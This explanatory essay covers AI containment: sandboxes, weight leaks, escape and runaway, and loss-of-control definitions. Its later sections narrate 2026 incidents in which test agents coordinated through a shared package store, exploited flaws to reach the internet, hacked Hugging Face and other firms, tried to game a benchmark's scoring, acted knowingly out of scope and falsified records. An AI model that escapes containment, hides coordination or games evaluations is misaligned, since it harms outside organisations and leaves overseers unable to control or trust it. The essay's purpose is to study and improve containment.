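# Safety engineering for AI systems that leak or escape from containment

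## What it means to contain an AI system

AI containment means keeping an AI system inside a boundary that its developer has authorised. The boundary covers the stored files that make up the system, the running copies of it, and what those copies do to the outside world. Developers depend on containment most while they train and test new models, because they do not yet know what those models can do. Containment draws on computer security, where the problem of confining untrusted programs dates from the early 1970s, and on industries that store dangerous materials. It became a practical concern in 2026. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares cases in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached real computer systems outside the authorised scope of their tests.

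### Weights, agents and sandboxes

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful output, and the developer saves the result as a file. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone on the internet can download. Other developers guard the file as a trade secret.

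A file of weights does nothing until a computer loads it and other software connects it to tools. An agent is a running copy of a model that uses tools and acts over many steps. An agent asked to fix a program might read the code, run it, read the error message, change a line and try again, with little or no human supervision. One set of weights can power many agents at once, and each may hold credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give it access to particular systems.

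A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which developers train or test an agent. The model itself often runs outside the sandbox, despite what the phrase "AI in a box" suggests. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, describes such a design. The model produces a command, and a control program passes it into the sandbox, where it runs. This kind of sandbox confines the agent's actions but does not protect the model's weights, which may be on another machine.

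Commercial models come with safeguards, such as training to decline dangerous requests and classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block risky activity. Testers often switch some of these off, because they learn little about whether a model can break into computers if a filter blocks every attempt. The developer needs to know what the model can do without them to decide how strong the safeguards must be. In a July 2026 incident, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it had run the cybersecurity test without its production classifiers to estimate the models' maximum capability.

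The sandbox must then do containment work that other safeguards would otherwise share. After the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure during the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the commercial product's software and standing instructions. This figure comes from the company's own early experiments, so its size deserves some caution.

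### What the boundary has to hold in

Weights, running copies and effects can each get out while the others stay put.

Model weights can leak by being copied. If an intruder copies them to an outside machine, the intruder can run the model without safeguards, even though every sandbox at the developer still works and no agent has escaped. Anyone can already run an open-weight model this way because its weights are public, but a company that runs its own copy in a sandbox can still contain that copy.

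Running copies of an AI system are processes on particular machines, and containing them means limiting their reach, or what they can affect from those machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "access" for the channels through which a system can affect the world, such as internet connectivity, cloud computing and outside tools. A credential extends an agent's reach without moving the agent. In the July incident, agents in OpenAI's test runs executed commands on Hugging Face's servers, partly by using other people's credentials. This did not require moving the weights, and OpenAI could shut down the runs on its own side, as it later did.

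A system's effects are what its actions leave behind, such as a message, a payment, or a published file. Raftari retells a case at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which a model published a malicious software package to a public library during what its instructions described as a simulation. Other people's computers can download and run such a package while the model stays where it is, and switching the model off would not have withdrawn the package.

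An operator can stop a running copy and revoke its credentials within minutes of noticing a problem. Undoing the system's effects is harder because it requires the cooperation of whoever was affected, and nobody can reliably recall a file once strangers have copied it.

### The parts of a test environment

OpenAI's report describes the fairly ordinary environment the company used before the incident. Each test run received its own container, a walled-off portion of a computer with its own files and programs. Inside it, the agent could have a command line, the Python programming language, a browser and the means to install software. Engineers controlled network access separately from the container, using rules that determined which outside addresses, if any, a run could contact.

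Agents used credentials to get extra software from an internal package store, a server that supplies public software libraries so that containers do not have to contact the public sources themselves. Some runs also had a web cache, which let agents read internet pages under central control. Monitoring software alerted staff to unusual activity. AISI divides the isolation in such a set-up into three kinds: limits on the tools a model may use, protection of the host computer, and control of the network.

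Containment also involves infrastructure outside the sandbox. AISI's list of what its researchers need includes computers to host models and a way to manage and audit calls to model providers.

Several of these parts are also openings in the containment, but agents need them to do useful work. An agent, like a human programmer, gets little done without software libraries or documentation. OpenAI's workloads had different needs, so some had stricter rules than others. AISI built its own toolkit partly because existing sandboxes were too restrictive; some could run Python code securely but gave the agent no access to files or the internet. Many of AISI's tests depend on outside services it does not control, for example when it studies how an agent responds to hostile content on the web.

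Arrangements made for convenience also create gaps in containment. OpenAI had given many runs the same credential for the package store. The containers were separate, but agents in different runs could all reach the store and used it to leave messages for one another.

Information also travels inward. For AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers placed OpenClaw, an open-source coding agent, in a sandbox whose only network connections were internal relays to language models, and prompted it to find out where it was. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred a staff member's full name and worked out which cloud provider AISI used. It also reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research from a list of more than a thousand model names. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same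 information.

The experiment shows how much a sandbox can reveal through the few connections it needs. It does not establish that agents investigate their surroundings unprompted, because OpenClaw was instructed to look. AISI worries that an agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. Removing more detail may not help, since an unusually empty environment is also a clue that the agent is being tested.

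### Hazard, barrier, release and design basis

Engineers who store dangerous substances have terms for containment problems, and those terms apply quite well to AI. A steel tank of liquid ammonia at a fertiliser plant is one example of such storage.

The hazard is the ammonia. A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm, so a full tank is hazardous even when nothing goes wrong. A barrier is a measure that by itself should stop or limit a release. The tank's barriers include its wall, the valve that shuts the inlet when the level rises too high, and the concrete basin that catches a spill.

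A release, which engineers also call a loss of containment, is any unauthorised crossing of the boundary. A cupful of ammonia dripping from a cracked weld in a tank counts as a release, even if the basin catches it and nobody is hurt, but an authorised transfer through a hose into a customer's lorry does not.

The design basis is the set of accidents that a protective system must withstand. The designers of a tank might have designed it to withstand overfilling, a fire next door and an earthquake of a certain strength, but not an airliner crash. If an airliner destroys the tank, it has still met its specification. Whether the designers chose the right accidents is a separate and often more important question.

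For an AI system, the hazard is what the model can do. Software containers, network filters and locked storage are barriers. Examples of a release are a stolen weights file, an agent working on a computer it has no permission to use, and a harmful package in a public software repository.

Developers seldom state a design basis by that name, but OpenAI's report comes close. The company's controls addressed uncontrolled outbound traffic, prohibited destinations and poor visibility into what a model did on the network, and they balanced security against usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". OpenAI's advice after the incident amounts to a much wider design basis, in which designers assume that models may find unknown software flaws, exploit them and attack the control systems themselves.

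Containing an AI system differs from containing ammonia in a tank because an AI system may search for weaknesses in its containment, and later models may be better at finding them. A barrier that held one model may therefore fail against its successor even if the barrier has not changed.

### From the confinement problem to continuous enforcement

Computer scientists studied confinement decades before any AI system needed it. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on his own confidential data. Programmers already knew how to stop such a program from reading files without permission. Lampson asked how to stop it from passing the customer's data to the program's owner. He noted that a leak is harder to catch than an incorrect result because, unlike an error, it generally leaves no evidence.

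He divided the channels through which a program can leak information into three classes. Storage channels are files and other memory that an unconfined program can read later. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services. Covert channels are things that were never meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on the machine's speed.

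Total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program, would be enough to stop the leaks, but Lampson judged it "quite impractical". He proposed a weaker rule that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined. For covert channels, he suggested that the system control the program's outward effects, which would slow the program somewhat, or that the customer accept a leak and cap its rate.

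The rule about called programs closely fits OpenAI's package store. Confined agents called the store, which had a path to the outside, so confinement depended on whether the store was trustworthy. In 2026, OpenAI similarly found that blocking direct internet access is not enough if agents can reach and exploit shared services that connect to the outside.

Lampson's program did what its author had written, but around 2010 writers on future AI began to consider confined systems that look for a way out themselves. The philosopher David Chalmers considered a "leakproof" simulated world, where developers would study an AI before giving it any access to the real one. He concluded that perfect confinement is unattainable. An AI is useless unless someone observes it, but observation lets information out, and a system far more intelligent than its observers could use that to win its release. He still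 thought simulated worlds were worth using for early and weaker systems, since partial confinement would give developers time to examine them.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treated confinement as a problem of limiting communication with the AI, with graded levels of contact and a class of questions considered safe to ask. In one version, the AI could answer only a few yes-or-no questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published related work in 2012 on controlling an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions.

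These proposals assumed a superintelligent prisoner and accepted severe restrictions on its use. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, doubted that working researchers would tolerate them, and distinguished three grades:

- Heavy containment should resist even a superintelligent system, at great cost to its usefulness.
- Medium containment adds modest costs that a responsible laboratory could bear in a competitive field.
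- Light containment is simple and convenient, and includes network firewalls, virtual machines (simulated computers that run inside real ones) and software sandboxes.

Much of the equipment in an ordinary test environment today counts as light on this scale. According to the 2017 guidelines, light measures would probably not be enough for a superintelligent system, but they could reduce the risk from less capable ones.

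Babcock and colleagues also found that critical flaws had been discovered within the previous two years in every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they examined. They therefore recommended layering several dissimilar mechanisms and adding detection systems to catch escape attempts in progress. They also warned that a researcher who finds the container unbearable may disable something essential to get work done. They saw containment as a tool for testing AI systems until developers could make them safe by other means, rather than as a long-term answer to AI safety.

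By 2026 the emphasis had moved from how strong the containment is to whether it still holds. Raftari calls containment a "system invariant", a condition that must hold at every moment and across every part of the system, including the shared services, credentials and monitors. On this view, "no internet access" is a claim that somebody has to test before and during every run. Raftari would have the system block any action an agent proposes unless it meets four conditions: the action is within the permitted scope, its target is on an approved list, its estimated risk is below a threshold, and the authorisation is still valid. The scheme is a proposal with hypotheses and a design for experiments, but no results yet.

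OpenAI drew a similar conclusion from its own incident. Its environments change quickly, and several unrelated changes over a few days can combine into a gap that no single engineer would notice. It now recommends that organisations continuously use their own AI agents to try to break the boundary, so that they find such gaps before anyone else does.

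## Leak, escape and runaway: three ways containment fails

Writers on AI often use "leak", "escape" and "runaway" interchangeably. When copies of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, spread across the internet in 2023, the article *Runaway LLaMA* called the event a runaway in its headline and an escape in its opening line, although the model itself had done nothing. Two questions separate the terms:

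- Did the system's own action carry it across the boundary?
- Can the operator still stop it?

A leak occurs when people or faults let something out of containment without the system acting to get out. An escape occurs when the system gets out through its own actions. A runaway occurs when growth or activity outpaces the operators' means of stopping it, whether inside or outside containment. One event can therefore be both a leak and a runaway.

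| | Operators can still stop it | It outpaces the operators |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has crossed the boundary | Normal operation | Agents fill a server faster than staff can shut them down |
| Leak | The only recipient of a misdirected weights file deletes it | Copies of a weights file multiply through file sharing |
| Escape | An agent reaches an outside computer and its developer ends the run | An agent keeps running on machines its developer cannot reach |

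An action counts as the system's own, whatever the reason for it. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026), which reviews 22 incident reports and 102 safety evaluations, treats any action aimed at a resource outside the permitted set as an out-of-scope attempt "regardless of intent". Investigators therefore do not have to establish the model's intent. The system that crosses the boundary must also be the one that acted. If a criminal uses an AI agent to steal another company's model weights, the stolen model has leaked, because it did not act itself.

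### Leaks: LLaMA and stolen weights

Meta introduced LLaMA in February 2023, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had kept their newest models private and offered access only through consumer products or programming interfaces. Meta instead let researchers download the weights if it approved their individual applications. Within days someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Copies spread over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file to one another without a central server. Vice described this as the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model.

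The approval process failed as a barrier because it controlled who received the files but apparently did little to stop recipients from passing them on. The leak became public as soon as the link appeared, and by then Meta could not undo it, because closing its own download page would not have removed anyone else's copy. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, a Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get round the approval process and defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, thought Meta had ended up in the worst position because most of the public still lacked access, while the model was "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out".

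US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley doubted that "leak" was the right word. Their letter to Meta's chief executive (U.S. Senate, 2023) put the word in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely. They asked what Meta had done to track the copies, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model in a sandbox run by Meta instead of giving them the files. This is a serious criticism of Meta's choice of barrier, but a release can be foreseeable and still be a leak. "Escape" was the wrong word for LLaMA because the model did not act. "Runaway" is easier to defend, since the copies spread beyond Meta's power to recall them.

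Theft is a simpler case because the owner has not even partly permitted it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A thief would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain a model's developer. The developer would still have its own copy, so nothing would appear to be missing.

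### Escapes: an attempt and an opening

The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, was an escape, because the agents under test got out of their sandbox themselves. Conger, in *Autonomous Threat*, quotes a Berkeley professor who blamed the sandbox, which she thought OpenAI had not built adequately. Both explanations can be true, because an escape requires both an opening in the boundary, which is enough for a leak, and an attempt by the agent to get out.

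Bouke puts this as a product:

*e = a × b*

The probability of escape at a given step is *e* = *ab*, where *a* is the probability that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt and *b* is the probability that the boundary lets such an attempt take effect. In one experiment that Bouke re-examines, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, so the environment failed to stop it in about half of the runs where it tried. Halving either *a* or *b* halves the risk, but the two are not wholly independent, because what an agent tries depends partly on what its surroundings offer and on which earlier attempts failed.

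Small risks of escape add up over repeated attempts. If an agent keeps trying until it either completes the task properly or escapes, and each attempt has a 1% chance of each outcome, the risk of escape over ten attempts is about 9%. If both chances are 10%, the risk is about 45%. An agent that is more likely to report that it is stuck and stop makes fewer attempts on average, which lowers the total risk even when the boundary is no stronger.

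### Runaway inside an intact boundary

A chemical reactor can run away while its walls still hold. Many industrial reactions give off heat, and heat makes them go faster. Their heat output rises roughly exponentially with temperature, but a cooling jacket removes heat only in proportion to the temperature difference between the vessel and the jacket.

Suppose a reactor produces 10 kilowatts of heat at 80 °C, and its heat output doubles with every further 10 °C. Its cooling jacket, held at 20 °C, removes 0.2 kilowatts for each degree of difference between them. At 80 °C the jacket removes 12 kilowatts, more than the reaction produces, so the reactor cools. Just above 83 °C, the reaction starts to produce heat faster than the jacket removes it, and the gap widens with each extra degree. At 90 °C the reaction produces 20 kilowatts and the jacket removes 14. At 100 °C the figures are 40 and 16.

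Nothing has left the vessel at this stage. Operators may still save the vessel by stronger means, such as injecting a chemical that stops the reaction. If they act too late, the pressure opens a relief valve or bursts the wall, and the runaway becomes a leak.

An agent can overwhelm its host in much the same way. Imagine an agent with permission to start helper processes on a server that sets no limit on their number. Each process starts another every minute, so the total keeps doubling. The operator has a tool that closes 100 processes a minute. After six minutes there are 64 processes, and the tool can close them faster than they multiply. A minute later there are 128, and the tool can't keep up. Soon the server runs out of memory, and even a command to close everything may fail because it needs memory to start.

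The network filter still works and no data has left the machine. Somebody could cut the power, so a runaway has to be judged by the means the operators have to stop it at that moment. A cap on the number of processes, or a power switch that does not depend on the server, would have kept this system under their control.

Some instabilities correct themselves instead of running away. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes "bursting" in early adaptive controllers, which adjusted their own settings as they ran machinery. During long quiet periods, the controller received too little varied input to correct its settings, so they drifted until the system began to oscillate. The oscillation provided the varied input the controller needed, and the system settled down again. Designers could not predict bursting because it appeared only when the controller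 ran real equipment, and a long quiet period did not prove that the system was stable.

Leaks, escapes and runaways can follow one another. A thief might run stolen weights as an agent in a badly built sandbox, and the agent might then escape from the thief. An escaped agent might publicly post a credential that strangers then use to copy the weights. Investigators need to classify each crossing separately, because a single label for the whole incident would hide the order in which the barriers failed.

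### Hard cases

Deliberately publishing a model's weights is not a release in the engineering sense, despite the everyday phrase "model release", because the developer authorised it. The aftermath still resembles that of a leak. Hosting platforms can take a model down, but as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, determined users can find copies elsewhere, and the developer cannot make anyone install a fix. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the growing number of shared models makes their spread and use hard to track. Unlike a developer whose weights leak, one that plans to publish can prepare, for example by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or giving partial access first. If a company runs the published weights as an agent in its own sandbox, the agent can still escape.

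Suppose staff leave a test connected to the internet by mistake, and the agent uses the connection to send data out. This is an escape, because the boundary is what the operator authorised, even if the network allowed more. If a faulty logging program had sent the same data out by itself, it would have been a leak. The term "escape" describes how the data crossed the boundary and does not shift blame from the staff to the agent, which may have had no way of knowing that the connection was a mistake.

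Bouke found an open route out of a supposedly isolated environment in 19 of the 22 incidents, alone or with other weaknesses. People mostly write incident reports after an attempt has succeeded, and these reports did not count blocked attempts, so the figure does not show that boundaries usually fail. In some of the incidents, agents stopped on their own after recognising that a target was real, so an escape can end without the operator's help.

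A model might also persuade a person to carry its weights out or to grant it access. This is an escape if the model's messages caused it, because sending them is an action by the model. The test is whether the person would have done it anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some people may want to free AI systems from restrictions for ethical reasons, perhaps after forming an emotional attachment to one. An employee who copies the weights out for such reasons, without prompting from the model, has caused a leak. Mixed motives will make some cases undecidable. Formal approval does not settle whether a case is an escape, because a manager who grants access because of a model's false statement has not really authorised what follows.

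Distillation, in which someone sends a model many questions and trains a second model to imitate the answers, fits these terms least well. The original weights never move, and the answers leave through a channel that the developer opened on purpose, which Lampson would have called legitimate. The second model gains some of the original's ability. If the developer's terms of use forbid this, "leak" is the nearest word, provided it is clear that capability leaked and the weights did not. The developer can close the accounts involved but cannot recall the second model.

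### Self-accelerating research

AI research itself might run away. If AI systems help produce a better model sooner, and that model helps produce its successor sooner still, progress feeds on itself, as heat does in a runaway reactor. This could happen even if every model involved stayed inside its authorised boundary.

A runaway occurs when events move too fast for staff to notice and act. Suppose a developer takes 24 weeks to build a new model and six weeks to test one for safety. If each generation halves the building time, the next three models take 12, 6 and 3 weeks, and the last arrives before staff have finished testing its predecessor. This is not yet a runaway, because staff could still halt the work by switching off the computers. A company that could stop but refuses to because it fears a competitor has a different problem, though the outcome may be similar.

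Some of the 2026 evidence concerns parts of such a loop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites experiments on "scaffold self-improvement", in which a system improves the software around a model, and treats this as a precursor worth tracking. Better software can make an agent more capable, but it does not by itself produce a new model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the length of tasks agents could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months, on average, since 2019. This average hides any recent change of pace, and larger budgets or more computing power could produce the same growth.

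To show that the whole loop exists, researchers would have to find that AI assistance shortened the time to the next model, and that the next model's assistance shortened it again, with staff, money and hardware held roughly constant. Measuring the parts separately does not establish whether the loop exists.

### When a release is a loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "loss of control" for cases where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The word "anyone's" excludes most leaks, because a thief who runs stolen weights controls that copy even though the developer does not. The cost condition excludes an escape that the developer can end by shutting down a run. According to Bouke, a United Nations scientific panel treated the largest incident of 2026 as an early warning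 of loss of human control, which is a weaker claim than saying control had been lost.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted a finer scale. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They sorted events by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm:

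- **Deviation** causes some harm but is easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses, a figure they adapted from a US government risk assessment. None of the 12 scenarios fell here.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight scenarios fell here, including one in which an AI locks administrators out of critical systems and recovery is slow.
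- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent. The other four scenarios fell here, and all of them ended in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues do not count a Deviation as loss of control. Their examples include a coding system that deleted a company's database against instructions, and an agent that bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. They relied on the 2025 edition of the international report, which used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and noted that this left it unclear whether cases where recovery is possible but very costly would count. The 2026 wording includes such cases, so the definition now covers Bounded cases as well as Strict ones.

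The scale handles some leaks poorly because Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for severity and persistence. Their graph therefore cannot show an event that is permanent but mild. Leaked weights may be such a case, since nobody can recall the file even if people use it for nothing worse than spam. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates severity from persistence more carefully. It bases its framework on whether regaining control is "extremely costly" or "impossible", and notes that the impossible cases will vary in severity and need not end in extinction.

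Other definitions set a lower bar. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that covers the deleted database, although Stix and colleagues doubt its drafters meant it to. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), loss of control begins when a model departs so far from its authorised constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes. An hour's runaway on a single server might meet that definition, but it would not meet the international report's, because cutting the power is easy.

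Control can also be lost without a containment failure. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists the inability to set or reset a system's goals as one way this can happen. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a passive form, in which competition and trust lead people to hand important decisions to AI systems until those decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Each system may be doing only what its owners authorised. The *Singapore Consensus* adds that people might cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems.

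The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* expects loss of control to set in gradually, as models gain influence over social, economic and other decisions. Stix and colleagues warn of a "creeping problem", in which it may be hard to say when control was lost. Alarms triggered by boundary crossings would not detect that kind of loss.

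## What the containment failures of 2026 show

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its old test records and found break-ins too. Over the following months, other companies, governments and outside researchers reported more. The Hugging Face case is the largest and best documented, and it began long before July.

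### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The first barrier to fail was the separation between test runs. Agents first wrote a file of their own to OpenAI's internal package store on 20 April, according to OpenAI's published table of events. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach, so it left a note in the store asking any other agent to upload the file. On 13 May, other agents began to find such notes and add their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The agents did this using their shared credential for the store and did not need a software flaw.

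The barrier between the sandbox and the internet failed next. By 26 May, agents had got online through a flaw in the store, partly by using information from the message board. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. OpenAI now concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

A month later, on 26 June, the agents took over the store itself by using another unknown flaw to gain administrator rights. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board and a route to other machines. However, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

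The run went on until heavy agent traffic knocked out the store late on 4 July. After a second alert the next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws they knew about and stopped giving new runs the shared credential. They also warned JFrog, which makes the store's software. Responders had known about the message board since 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of it and its significance. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

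The repair lasted less than two days. The rebuilt store came online early on 6 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. By that afternoon they had a new message board. Many of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the first board and the first route to the internet were open. On the night of 9 July, one agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent reached the internet through the store instead.

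On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early the next morning agents extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from a single compromised process to administrator access across several groups of servers. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories.

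Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alert, on 19 July, was about agents in further test runs seizing administrator rights on its research computers, rather than about the break-in at Hugging Face. Some of these agents used keys that earlier agents had left in the package store. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had kept on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and that it had come across OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. Nine days after its agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI concluded that they were probably responsible for the break-in and began shutting down the tests.

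### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents used the July message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 95% of those involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

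Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test, ExploitGym, was scored, whereas OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding the test's solutions. An agent passes an ExploitGym task by submitting a "flag", a piece of hidden data that proves it has broken in. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their logs and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

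Most of the agents that went looking for a way to cheat were stuck. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, some of which are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there.

Unclear instructions explain little of the agents' behavior. The prompts told each agent to use one specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. Agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope but joined it anyway, often on the grounds that it would help the other agents. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt so that the others could learn from the result.

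OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the May message board, the takeover of OpenAI's own machines, the strength of its safeguards or the quality of its response, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of the 27 June alert. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

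The investigators spent six days on site and could not run the main model themselves. They took no fee, though they used about $400,000 of free credit for OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, so they gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that agents had falsified. The investigators' counts seem more reliable than their findings about motives, because they traced 100 sampled messages to their senders and concluded that they held transcripts for the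 agents behind well over 95% of the relevant traffic.

### Anthropic and the tests at Irregular

Anthropic began reviewing its test runs on 23 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and found that across six of them, models had broken into a total of three outside organisations.

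The missing barrier was network isolation. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a security firm that builds such tests for several AI developers, had left an internet connection open, although Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The prompts also set no limit on where the models could look for the flag.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious package that Raftari describes. The package stayed public for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it, including one at a security company. The model then used that company's credentials to get further in. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000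 outside targets and broke into one. It stopped when it worked out that the target was unrelated to the exercise.

The earliest of these runs took place in April. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on the day the search began and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

The first count was too low. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Its total is four incidents in seven runs.

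Other developers had used the same testing firm. On 4 August OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into a real website after mistakenly being given internet access in a test at Irregular. The website had the same name as a fictional company. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), a person familiar with the matter gave a slightly different explanation, saying that the connection was there to make the tests realistic but that the companies had never fully agreed on how to run them.

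Meta reported a similar case on 5 August. A misconfigured test at Irregular had let one of Meta's models onto the internet, and the model hacked another company. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also in tests that Irregular ran. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) notes that Google disclosed this only after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*.

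The Next Web's article *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's cases as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures. This explains well how the same opening appeared at several companies, but not why one model then stopped when it recognised a real target while another carried on.

### A connection left open on purpose

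The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers to find out what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

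Most of the 19 came from one line of activity between 25 and 28 July. An agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. The agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

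On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within an hour. However, its monitoring was not built to track tests as they ran, and the activity had already been going on for three days.

AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox, which is right in the narrow sense that the agents stayed inside their virtual machines and the network was open by design. But AISI had authorised them to download tools, not to deceive strangers, so the effects of their actions still crossed the boundary. A person reading code stopped the worst outcome, and AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases.

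### Government websites and the autumn cases

On 24 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a public portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June, 14 weeks earlier. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose the incident. OpenAI replied that its models had taken actions the company did not intend.

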